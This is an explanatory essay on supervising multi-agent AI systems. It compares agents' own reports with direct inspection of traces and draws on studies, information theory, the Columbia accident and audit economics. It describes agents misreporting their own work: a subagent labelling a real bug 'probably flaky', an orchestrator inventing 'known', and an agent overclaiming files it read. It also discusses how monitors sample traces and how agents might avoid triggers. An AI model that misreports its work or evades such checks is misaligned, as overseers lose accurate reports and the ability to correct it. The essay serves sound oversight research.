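# Direct observation versus summarized reports in supervising layered AI systems

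## What supervisors of layered AI agents can look at

In a layered AI system, at least one AI agent stands between a person and the agents that do the work. The person gives a goal to a lead agent, which splits it up and hands the parts to other agents, and the person usually gets back a page of text. An agent here means a language model working in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop as planning, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and repeating. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and feeds the results back to the model.

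In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer about to release a payments service first asks an agent to review the code repository. The agent starts three others, one to look for security holes, one to check style, and one to run the tests. All but one of the 412 tests pass. The failing test, which checks refunds, expected 1,200 yen and got 1,199. The testing agent reruns only that test, and it passes.

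Each layer shows less of the failure than the one below it. The terminal output includes the test's name, the two amounts and a line number. The testing agent's closing message reads "411 of 412 tests pass; one refund test is probably flaky", meaning that it fails at random. The lead agent merges three such messages into one page, where the sixth bullet reads "tests pass (one known flaky test)". The engineer's screen shows only the top of that page, which lists the review as complete with two minor security suggestions. In fact, the test fails whenever other refund tests run before it, because the service carries a fraction of a yen over from one refund to the next, and it will do the same with real customers.

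The engineer is the *overseer*, the person who is responsible for the system and can stop it, correct it or accept its work. The lead agent is the *orchestrator*, and the three agents below it are *subagents*. Each run leaves a *trace*, the step-by-step record of an agent's tool calls, their results and its messages. The closing message is a *work report*, an agent's own account of what it did and achieved. A report is *unfaithful* if it contains a claim that the trace contradicts or does not support, whatever the agent intended. The word "known" is enough to make the orchestrator's page unfaithful, because no trace records an earlier instance of the failure.

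*Overclaiming* is reporting work, or a degree of completion, that the agent's own trace shows did not happen. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told its user that it had read the full source of a service, about 100 files, but the transcript showed that it had touched 41. *Omission* is leaving a known gap out of the report without making an explicit false claim, as at the top of the engineer's page.

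According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, a parent agent receives a subagent's final message but not its tool calls or their results. The parent may summarize that message again before the user sees anything. Subagents can start their own subagents, so there may be more layers than the user asked for. The traces are kept in separate files, at least for a while, and an engineer can open them.

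Subagents pass limited information back to the orchestrator by design. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with logs and search results. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes an orchestrator that checked on a running subagent and pulled in its whole raw transcript. The transcript's tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) then stayed in the orchestrator's working context for every later turn. So the orchestrator normally works from reports too, and often has little more information about the terminal output than the engineer does.

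In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested how delegation affects accuracy by giving four models lists of facts to look up on the web. In one setup, a single agent did the searching; in the others, an orchestrator passed items to fresh subagents and saw only their final answers. When a website refused a visit, the single agent still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. The single agent could see the refusal and try elsewhere.

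In one delegated run, the orchestrator mistook a 2026 novel for a film and asked for the film's release year. The subagent's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer. The percentages should be interpreted cautiously because refusals were more common under delegation, the affected items may have been harder, and instructing subagents to report their failures helped only a little. The lost error message is probably only part of the explanation.

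### Five records, ranked by whose word they rest on

*Direct observation* means looking at traces, files or the state of the environment without relying on a supervised agent's account. The table lists five things the engineer could look at, starting with the one that depends least on an agent's account.

| Record | In the example | What the engineer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| State of the environment | The repository, and the result when the engineer runs the tests | That no agent changed the tests or the setup |
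| Tool logs | The subagent's command and the terminal output | That the harness logged everything and the command was the right one |
| Written reasoning | "Passes alone, so probably flaky" | That this text had something to do with the decision |
| Work report | "411 of 412 tests pass; one refund test is probably flaky" | The subagent's choice of facts and words |
| Orchestrator's summary | "Tests pass (one known flaky test)" | Both agents' choice of facts and words |

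*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows why supervisors should check the environment first. A user was getting missing-table errors from a database. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run. The restart showed that the fix had failed, without the user having to judge whether the agent was honest.

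But agents can change the environment through their actions, even though its state doesn't depend on what they report. If a subagent edits the refund test to expect 1,199, every test in the repository will pass. The end state also doesn't show earlier changes, such as an agent deleting a file and putting it back.

Tool logs contain the history, and the harness writes them, so the subagent can't misquote terminal output in them. But the subagent chooses the commands, so if it runs the tests in only one folder or prints only the last ten lines, the log is accurate but incomplete. If the agent can write to where the harness keeps its logs, they belong further down the table. Even a good log can leave some disputes unresolved. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims from real coding sessions that a user had challenged and the agent had then retracted or corrected. For 56 of them, the records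 did not establish the state of the work well enough to classify what had gone wrong.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Where the trace keeps this text, the overseer has good evidence that the model produced it at that moment, but not that it drove the action. The subagent wrote that the test passes alone and is therefore probably flaky, and then it reported a probably flaky test. That reasoning may have produced the report, or the subagent might have reported the same thing after different reasoning, because training had rewarded reports that sound finished. Yang and colleagues note that current reward signals may favor completion-oriented answers, while faithful self-reporting is harder to measure. An overseer can't tell which explanation is right by reading the trace once. Someone would have to alter the reasoning, run the step again and see whether the report changed.

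Reid and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own vocabulary. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a human. They make no claim about the underlying mechanism.

An overseer learns less from asking the agent afterwards than from reading its reasoning, because the answer is another work report. Garg asked the orchestrator to criticize its own handling of the session, and it ranked the status checks as the largest use of resources. Garg accepted the transcript dumps and timings as facts but treated the ranking as the orchestrator's account, because no one had measured the resources each call used.

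### Authorship, accuracy and sufficiency

People who disagree about whether to trust a summary are often considering different questions: who wrote it, whether it is accurate, or whether it contains what the overseer needs. A summary that is satisfactory on one of these points may still fail on the others.

The important distinction in authorship is between an agent's own report and an *independent summary*, a summary of a trace by a person or model other than the agents whose work it describes. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses a separate model. The model receives the report and the trace that preceded it, compares each checkable claim with the records, and returns a verdict with the supporting excerpt. An independent reader works from the terminal output rather than the subagent's selection from it, so it at least has access to the two yen amounts. It can still misread a long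 trace, and if it runs on the same model as the subagent, it may well make the same mistake about the same test.

The orchestrator's page doesn't give supervisors a useful independent view of the subagents, though it appears to, because the orchestrator writes it from their messages and not from their traces. The page also covers some of the orchestrator's own work, such as how it split the job and what it asked for.

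A report is accurate if its claims match the trace, whether or not the work went well. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. They point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or a successful one falsely. "One refund test fails, cause unknown" would have been accurate and very useful to the engineer, even though the job was unfinished.

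A summary can be accurate, whoever writes it, and still be insufficient. "411 of 412 tests pass" is nearly useless for deciding whether refunds work. The overseer's needs depend on the decision at hand, which the summary's writer may not know about. Some designs set a minimum for what a subagent's report must include. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a scheme for coordinating research agents, each subtask's result includes a summary, an outcome marked resolved or unresolved, references to the evidence, and any outstanding gaps if time runs out. Claude Code's harness labels a subagent's output as partial when the subagent stops at its turn limit, according to Anthropic's documentation. This label is useful because it doesn't rely on the subagent. For the engineer, a link from the word "flaky" to the terminal output would probably have been enough.

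### Why nobody can read everything

An engineer supervising three subagents could spend an afternoon reading their traces and ignore their reports. This becomes impractical fairly quickly as the job grows.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995 in a 129-page argument. The new work restates the whole argument in 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that this took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and roughly 6 billion output tokens. It also describes a later run with 1,000 agents.

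Suppose a token is worth 0.75 words and a person reads 250 words a minute:

- 6 billion tokens × 0.75 = 4.5 billion words
- 4.5 billion words ÷ 250 = 18 million minutes, or 300,000 hours

That is 150 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. To keep pace with the agents, more than 1,100 people would have had to read day and night for the 11 days. A 1% sample would take one reader a year and a half. Both conversion rates are rules of thumb for English prose, and Lean code takes much longer to read. The figure also excludes the files and compiler messages that the agents read, which a full trace contains.

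Outsiders got to read only a short selection of the agents' reasoning. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* prints verbatim excerpts, "chosen mostly by Claude", and the company did not verify the mathematics in them. So even raw quotations can amount to a supervised agent's account of itself when the agent selects them. The excerpts are still informative. In one, an agent can't settle whether a number is 1 or 2 and writes that it will just trust another agent's figure, but then finds an argument for 2. In another, an agent discovers that a lemma is false after passing it in review with a tick and the words "true on its own".

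None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because its correctness never rested on an agent's report. The agents' platform marked the theorem "Proved" at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day. That mark was itself a kind of summary, because the platform checks each statement separately and assumes that the statements it depends on hold. One agent told staff that the honest wording for the moment was "pending the independent re-check". Anthropic reports that the team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source as a single project, which fails to build if the final theorem rests on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside program confirmed that the statement proved was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, the core that does the checking. A separately written kernel also accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to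 formalize the same theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran the outside program himself.

A checker also has weak points. Five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean displayed with the same check marks as a valid one. The proof exploited a discrepancy, outside the kernel, between two ways Lean evaluates a piece of text. Asking Lean to list the proof's axioms reveals the trick, because the proof needs an extra axiom that would have made Anthropic's build fail. So even when a machine does the checking, somebody has to know which line of its output to look at.

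Most work that people give to agents has no such checker. Reid and colleagues observe that software suits agents because programs can verify much of the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to judge the work. The payments service did have tests, and one of them caught the bug, but the engineer never saw it.

The person answerable for a layered system has to decide when to read the low-level records and when the summary is enough. Direct evidence on AI agents is only a few years old, so older fields are worth consulting. Information theory and economics address what reports lose as they pass through layers and what a check is worth. Surveys and field experiments cover managers' *skip-level contact*, meaning contact with people two or more levels below that bypasses the manager in between. Military historians have studied the *directed telescope*, their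 name for trusted officers whom a commander sends to observe and report outside the normal chain of command. For AI agents, there are controlled experiments on the reports they write, observations of those reports in everyday use, studies of people checking agents' work, and tests of software that reads the traces for the overseer.

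## Theory: what is lost when reports pass through layers

In *Organizations* (1958), the social scientists James March and Herbert Simon, writing about offices and companies, used the term *uncertainty absorption* for drawing an inference from evidence and passing on the inference without the evidence. This happened with the refund test. The testing agent passed on its guess that the test was flaky but not the evidence behind it. The orchestrator had nothing to check the guess against, and it dropped the "probably" when it reworded the message.

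March and Simon thought that whoever first turns the facts into a conclusion has a lot of influence, because people further up have to accept the conclusion more or less as it stands. They didn't assume that this person is dishonest or careless. If nobody drew conclusions along the way, all the evidence would go to the top, where nobody would have time to read it.

According to Haeffele and Hobson's *Inside Leviathan*, Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, described two sources of error in the reports that pass through a bureaucracy. The first is ordinary noise, which grows with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Tullock called this "whispering down the lane". The second is ambition. Superiors who can't measure performance promote people who please them, so subordinates' opinions drift toward the superior's own.

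In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) went further, claiming that officials inevitably distort what they relay. "Climbers" want power, "conservers" want security, and officials devoted to a cause want to protect it. Downs expected these distortions to often accumulate from level to level, leaving the people at the top with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. But he offers this as a hypothesis and omits the supporting argument to fit a word limit. Researchers would have to measure distortion to support a claim as strong as "inevitably", and later work in firms tried to measure it.

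A subagent isn't seeking promotion, but its reports will still lean toward good news if Yang and colleagues are right that training may favor answers that sound complete. This bias could be worse than a bureaucracy's in one respect. Officials want different things and sometimes counter one another's slant, whereas agents running on the same model probably slant their reports the same way at every layer.

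### How small losses compound

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models accumulating loss mathematically to explain why firms don't grow forever. Suppose every manager has *s* subordinates, the firm has *n* levels, and a fraction α of each subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. The bottom level then has sⁿ⁻¹ workers, and the firm's output is proportional to (αs)ⁿ⁻¹.

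With five subordinates per manager, four levels and α = 0.9, the 125 workers at the bottom accomplish about as much as 91 perfectly directed workers would. With a fifth level, 625 workers accomplish about as much as 410 would. The firm produces more, but each worker contributes less to the owner's aims for the same wage, and at some size another level costs more than it brings in.

Williamson was counting lost control, which includes orders that go astray on the way down. The same arithmetic applies to reports on the way up if each layer preserves a fixed share of what matters:

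- after one layer, 0.9 = 90%
- after two, 0.9² = 81%
- after three, 0.9³ = 72.9%
- after ten, 0.9¹⁰ = 35%

A hierarchy with 11 levels has ten handoffs, and 11 levels is the top of the range in *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*. The paper used simulations to compare ways of slowing control loss, including adding a second hierarchy alongside the first.

The 73% depends on the losses being equal, independent and unrepaired, and each assumption can easily fail. If one layer loses half of what matters and the other two lose nothing, 50% arrives, and removing either of the other two won't help. The refund case was closer to this, because the testing agent's first message left out most of the useful detail.

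Independence means that each layer drops its 10% regardless of what the layer below dropped. If every layer drops the same kind of detail, such as line numbers, the first layer removes all of it and the total stays at 90% through the later layers.

Repairing losses at each layer matters most. If each layer would lose 10% of the information and a check at each handoff recovers half of that, each layer preserves 95% and three layers preserve 86%. A layer that goes back to the original trace does even better, because it avoids the losses from earlier layers. For example, if the orchestrator reads the terminal output itself, the subagent's wording no longer limits what the orchestrator can report.

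van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, let the quality of communication change over time in a simulation, where Williamson had kept it fixed. Their conclusion is as gloomy as their title, but they present it as a plausible conjecture. Neither model supplies a value for α in a real organization, let alone in a system of AI agents. The 90% is an illustration, and 99% or 60% would be just as consistent with the theory.

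### What a summary can't contain, and what a reader can't absorb

Information theory gives a result that doesn't depend on any such number. Let X be the fact that the overseer cares about, such as whether the payments service mishandles refunds. Let Y be the trace and Z a summary written from the trace alone. The notation X → Y → Z means that once Y is fixed, Z doesn't depend on X in any further way. The *data-processing inequality* then holds:

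I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y), the *mutual information*, is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, measured in bits. In words, the summary can't carry more information about the fact than the trace does. The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because the summary adds nothing for someone who already has the trace. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

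Suppose that a bug and a false alarm are equally likely beforehand, and that each layer has a 10% chance of reversing the answer it passes on. After one layer, the answer is right 90% of the time but carries only 0.53 of the original 1 bit, so nearly half the information is lost. After three layers, it is right about 76% of the time and carries 0.20 bits. The 76% is higher than Williamson's 73% because a second reversal sometimes undoes the first.

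The inequality allows for perfect summaries, because the two sides are equal if Z keeps everything in Y that bears on X. The single sentence "The refund test expected 1,200 yen, got 1,199, and passes when run alone" may lose almost nothing the engineer needs from a long log. The inequality also stops applying if the orchestrator reruns the tests, because its summary then draws on the repository as well as on the subagent's work. But if the subagent reports only that the test is "flaky", the orchestrator can't recover the yen amounts by reasoning about that report.

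The trace contains at least as much information as the summary, but it doesn't follow that the overseer should always read the trace. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract, given unlimited time, memory and skill. For a real engineer, reading is one more lossy step. Let R be what the engineer takes away from an hour with the trace, and S what the same engineer takes away from the summary. By the theorem, I(X; R) ≤ I(X; Y) and I(X; S) ≤ I(X; Z), but these bounds don't determine whether R or S is more informative.

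Suppose a trace has 1,000 pages, one of them reveals the bug, and the engineer has time to read ten. Ten random pages give a 1% chance of finding it. A mediocre summary that mentions the bug half the time gives a 50% chance. The trace becomes the better option if the engineer knows to search it for the word "failed", which takes a few seconds. So the trace's advantage depends heavily on whether the reader knows what to look for.

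Downs recognized this constraint too. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* summarizes his point that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. An engineer with an hour can read sixty one-minute reports or one hour-long log.

In *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1988) model managers who all want the same thing, so nobody has a reason to slant a report. But each manager has limited attention, so each has to choose what to know as well as what to do, and may fail to understand a subtle message. Delegating the reading makes sense for such a team, even though everyone is honest and hardworking, because someone close to the work can attend to details that the person at the top could not use.

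This is probably the best theoretical case for summaries, but it assumes that reporters don't slant what they pass on, and Downs thought they inevitably would. An overseer of AI agents has limited attention and may also have unreliable reporters. Which problem is worse is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between models or kinds of task.

### Random loss, selective loss and invention

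Williamson's α lumps together failures that call for different remedies. In random loss, details drop out regardless of what they imply. In selective loss, the missing details have something in common, such as being bad news. Invention adds a claim that the evidence doesn't support, like the word "known" in the orchestrator's page.

Selective loss is easy to underestimate if you look only at the average. Suppose 90% of the items in a trace are good news and 10% are bad, and each layer passes on 99% of the good and 70% of the bad. After three layers, 91% of all items reach the overseer, which looks much better than Williamson's 73%. But only 34% of the bad news, which the overseer usually needs most, gets through.

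| | Asking the same agent again | Asking a second reporter | Looking directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss | Helps if the agent still has the evidence and drops different details each time | Helps | Helps if the overseer looks in the right place |
| Selective loss | Seldom helps, since the same bias applies | Helps if the reporter doesn't share the bias | Helps if the overseer chooses what to look at |
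| Invention | Helps only if the invented detail changes between answers | Helps if the reporter reads the trace and not the first report | Settles most cases, though proving that something never happened can mean searching everything |

A second reporter can recover much of what is lost at random. If one three-layer chain delivers an item 73% of the time, at least one of two independent chains delivers it about 93% of the time. All of that gain comes from independence, and two subagents running on the same model may not be independent. Two reporters that both start from the orchestrator's page aren't independent, no matter how different they are.

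Downs argued that redundant channels and ways to bypass intermediate levels look inefficient but are necessary, because without them top officials can't tell how much the official channel distorts information. According to Haeffele and Hobson, Tullock's preferred way to supervise subordinates was to review their work at random and without warning. Random selection addresses selective loss in particular, because the subordinate no longer chooses what the superior sees. Such checks take time and can undermine the layer they bypass, so these drawbacks have to be weighed against the information gained.

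### The Columbia foam strike

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents how an engineering analysis lost detail as it moved up through NASA's management. On January 16, 2003, about 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Between those dates, engineers from NASA and its contractors, working as the Debris Assessment Team, tried to estimate the damage. They reported to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, and he reported to the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired.

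The team used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had validated it for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger than that, though the team thought it might be 640 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick.

The engineers discounted this alarming result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and partly because it did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. But nobody knew whether Crater still overestimated damage so far outside its tested range. They made a similar judgment about the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. A formula based on ice impacts predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not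 get through because it is lighter than ice. Uncertainty absorption had therefore begun with the engineers, the people closest to the evidence.

On January 24, the team briefed McCormack for 40 minutes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers stressed that they didn't know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far beyond its database. They concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the mismatch in size appeared at the very bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, told the board that "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" would be a more accurate title.

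An hour later, McCormack summarized the briefing for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. McCormack said that the analysis was incomplete and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, the place it hit and the angle. But McCormack introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and didn't mention that the foam was far outside the range for which anyone had tested Crater. The managers therefore heard that the inputs were uncertain but not that the calculation itself might be meaningless. This was selective loss, even if McCormack didn't mean to hide anything.

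Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs between flights, and McCormack agreed. A log entry at 8:59 recorded that there appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue. The meeting's official minutes didn't mention the foam.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions behind the analysis to McCormack's group or to Ham's, and that both meetings had focused on its conclusion. It faulted the engineers for not giving a range of uncertainty and the managers for not demanding one. It also observed that information tends to get "rolled-up", meaning abbreviated and simplified, as it rises through a hierarchy, and criticized NASA for using slides in place of technical papers.

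Good news also reached more people than bad news. An engineer at NASA's Langley center simulated a landing with two flat tires, in case the foam had damaged the landing gear. The favorable results went to a broad group of engineers at the Johnson center, while the least favorable went only to the engineer's managers and a few selected colleagues.

The three-minute summary does not fully explain the accident. The board wrote with hindsight, knowing which caveat had mattered. The shuttle program tracked 5,396 hazards, so its managers couldn't have studied the evidence behind all of them. The people who had the whole analysis also wrongly concluded that the flight was safe. On January 27 a manager asked several Johnson engineers whether they agreed with that conclusion, and they all did. Reading the full analysis would have shown Ham the problem with Crater, but it might not have changed the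 decision.

Most of those engineers still wanted photographs of the wing. Staff had made three requests for images from outside NASA, and managers had not pursued them. The engineers then had to show that pictures were a "mandatory" need, which was hard to do without pictures. Unlike anything in the briefing, a photograph wouldn't have depended on Crater or on anyone's judgment about it, though it might not have shown the full extent of the damage.

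Ham also had a source outside the formal chain, Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert who had told managers early on that the strike was only a maintenance matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers welcomed this opinion and sought no others. Downs had recommended bypasses as a check on distortion, but a bypass adds little independent information when it reaches someone who already agrees with the people at the top.

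The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards, analyze hazards and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs, so it would have less reason than the shuttle program to leave out bad news.

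## Theory: when a direct check is worth its cost

The engineer in the refund case would have gained a lot by opening one terminal log, but couldn't have known that beforehand, and most logs hold no surprises. The decision to read has to rest on averages. Let p be the chance that a report contains a serious misreport, d the chance that someone who reads the trace catches it, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of reading. Reading pays when

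p × d × L > c

Suppose that one report in twenty contains a serious misreport, an engineer who reads the trace catches 60% of these misreports, and each catch saves $2,000. Reading the trace takes half an hour, which costs $40 of the engineer's time. It is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 on average, or $20 more than it costs. The table changes one of these four terms at a time.

| Term | Starting value | Reading stops paying |
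|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious misreport (p) | 5% | below 3.3% |
| Chance of catching it (d) | 60% | below 40% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $2,000 | below $1,333 |
| Cost of reading (c) | $40 | above $60 |

A margin of $20 is small when p and d are guesses, but the size of the loss often decides whether reading is worth its cost. A perfect reader would raise the value of reading only from $60 to $100, because d can't exceed 1. The loss can easily differ by a factor of a thousand between a wrong heading in an internal memo and a wrong refund to every customer. If the loss is $200,000, reading is worth its cost even when only one report in 3,000 is bad.

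L includes only the loss that reading avoids. If the refund error would show up in the next day's accounts and cost $100 to reverse, L is at most $100. If the money can no longer be recovered, L is zero for that payment, and reading can only prevent later losses. So reading a trace is usually worth more before a payment is released than after.

The engineer doesn't have to read the whole trace. Suppose that searching it for failed commands costs $10 and catches 40% of serious misreports, and that reading the rest costs $30 and catches a further 20%. The search is worth $40, but reading the rest is worth only $20, which is less than it costs, so the engineer should do only the search.

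A cheaper check can make reading the trace unnecessary. Suppose the engineer first reruns the whole test suite, which exposes half of all serious misreports. A clean result lowers p from 5% to about 2.6%. If the reader still catches 60% of the remaining misreports, reading the trace is worth about $31, which is less than it costs. False alarms also reduce the value of reading. If the reader wrongly suspects one sound report in ten and each suspicion wastes $100, false alarms remove about half of the original $20 gain.

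### Random samples and targeted checks

An overseer with thousands of traces can't estimate p for each one, but can read some at random. If a share f of the traces are bad and a reader notices a bad one with probability d, each reading finds a problem with probability fd. The chance that n independent readings all find nothing is (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad trace is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

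If 5% of traces are bad (f = 5%), a perfect reader needs to read 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one bad trace, and a reader who notices half of the bad ones needs to read 91. The total number of traces hardly matters once it is large, so 45 is enough for a perfect reader whether there are ten thousand traces or a million. With only 100 traces, five of them bad, a perfect reader needs 37.

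Sampling measures common faults well. If 37% of a company's reports were unfaithful, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, a random sample of 100 reports would usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of that rate. But a reader who notices only half of the unfaithful reports would put the rate at about 18%, and a larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. To correct for this, the overseer could plant known errors in some reports and count how many the reader finds.

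Finding one bad trace is also easier than finding every kind of fault. Suppose d is 50% because the reader always notices invented test results and never notices wrong arithmetic. After 91 readings, the reader will probably have found an invented result, but they will never find the wrong arithmetic, however many traces they read.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If one trace in a thousand is bad, a sample of 45 has only a 4% chance of including a bad one. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, a perfect reader would need to read about 2,300 traces, and a reader who notices half of the bad ones would need to read about 4,600. A clean sample isn't very reassuring either. Even if 6% of all traces were bad, a perfect reader would find none in about one of every sixteen samples of 45.

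When faults are rare and expensive, choosing traces by risk is usually better than choosing them at random. Suppose a system produces 10,000 traces a week, and ten of them each hide a misreport that costs $50,000. With the same reader as before, a random trace is worth 0.001 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $30, which is less than the $40 it costs to read. Now suppose a rule flags any trace in which an agent changed payment code, deleted data or reran a failed test. It flags 200 traces, including eight of the ten bad ones. Reading a flagged trace is worth $1,200 on average, and reading all 200 catches about five bad ones a week. Reading 200 random traces a week would catch about one every eight weeks.

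Such rules only cover dangers someone has thought of. Reading a random sample of the unflagged traces can reveal a common problem that the rule misses, but it will almost never find two bad traces among 9,800. The rule should also rely on tool logs or the state of the files, because if it relies on agents to flag their own risky work, a misreport can keep a trace out of the flagged group. In the refund case, the log of the rerun test would have been enough to flag the trace.

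### When the reporter has something to gain

Up to this point, p has been a fixed number. Economists have mostly studied people who adjust what they report to the chance that someone will check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor and a business owner whose income varies. Only the owner knows the income unless there is an audit, which costs money and reveals it without error. The two agree in advance on what the owner will pay and when an audit will happen. The argument has three steps:

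1. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on income, because the owner would always claim whichever income led to the lowest payment. So the unaudited payment is a fixed sum.
2. The owner has to ask for the audit. The payment after an audit, plus the audit's cost, must therefore be less than the fixed sum, or the owner would never ask.
3. A lower payment helps the owner most when income is low. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best agreement therefore audits only incomes below some threshold.

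Ordinary debt works this way, since the borrower pays a fixed amount and outsiders examine the books only after a default. Insurance with a deductible is similar, because the insurer doesn't investigate losses too small to claim.

Townsend then showed that auditing every low claim can be wasteful. Suppose an owner earns either $100 or $40, owes $50 in a good year and $30 in a bad one, and forfeits everything if caught lying. After a good year, an honest owner keeps $50. An owner who falsely claims to have earned $40 keeps $70 without an audit and nothing with one. If the investor audits a share π of low claims, a lying owner keeps 70 × (1 − π) dollars on average, which is less than the honest owner's $50 once π exceeds about 29%. Auditing 30% of low claims therefore deters an owner who cares only about average income as well as auditing all of them. Harsher penalties would allow even fewer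 audits.

Townsend's investor audits bad news because reporting it saves the owner money. Coding agents may lean toward reporting good news instead. The claims to verify are those that would benefit the reporter if they were false, so a coding agent's "tests pass" probably deserves an audit more than its "I couldn't finish" does.

Townsend's investor and owner sign an agreement beforehand, whereas each side in an inspection game chooses what to do based on what it expects the other to do. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and checking a passenger costs €1.50.

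- If inspectors check everyone, all passengers buy tickets, and the checks bring in no fines.
- If all passengers buy tickets, the transport company saves money by ending the checks.
- If there are no checks, passengers who care only about money stop buying tickets.
- If nobody buys a ticket, each check brings in €60 for €1.50, so the company starts checking again.

No outcome is stable if either side always does the same thing, so each has to mix its choices. Passengers are indifferent between paying and evading when inspectors check 5% of them, because the average fine per evaded trip (5% of 60) then equals the fare of 3. The company is indifferent between checking and not checking when 2.5% of passengers evade, because the average fine collected per check (2.5% of 60) then equals the check's cost of 1.50. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. Cheaper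 checks would reduce evasion but leave the check rate at 5%. If inspectors noticed only half of the evaders they checked, the check rate would have to double to 10%.

Checks have to be unpredictable, because a passenger who knows where the ticket inspectors are will buy a ticket only there. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, although the actual figures roughly matched the formula for the check rate. Avenhaus suggests that habitual evaders were recognizing the inspectors before they could check anyone. Inspectors can also vary the rate of checks. Avenhaus notes that arms control inspections should be more frequent where violations are more profitable, and that violations concentrate there too.

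The check rate can be public. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy in advance and commit to it. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a credible announcement leads the inspected state to comply. An overseer could similarly announce that someone will read 5% of traces, as long as the agents can't tell which ones.

### Agents that don't respond to checks

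An AI agent has no money at stake during a run, but checks could still affect reports in two ways. The agent's instructions might mention that someone will read the trace, which might change how it reports. Or developers might use the results of checks in training, so that later versions make fewer false reports. If neither happens, p is the same whether the overseer reads every trace or none.

| Conclusion | If the agent responds to checks | If it doesn't |
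|---|---|---|
| Read when p × d × L > c | Holds, but deterrence is an additional benefit | Holds |
| The sampling formula | Holds for the current share of bad traces | Holds |
| Choose traces by risk | Holds, but an agent may learn to avoid the triggers | Holds |
| Audit 29% of suspect claims instead of all | Holds, given a large enough penalty | Fails, because false claims remain in the other 71% |
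| Set the check rate at fare ÷ fine | Holds | Fails, because no rate changes behavior |
| Choose some traces at random | Stops the agent from preparing for a check | Makes the sample representative |

How an overseer should interpret good results depends on whether the agents change their behavior in response to checks. Suppose the overseer reads 5% of the traces for a month and finds no misreports. If the agents respond to checks, the checks may be the reason, and misreports could return if the checks stopped. If the agents don't respond, the clean month is evidence that misreports are uncommon, and the overseer can reasonably read fewer traces.

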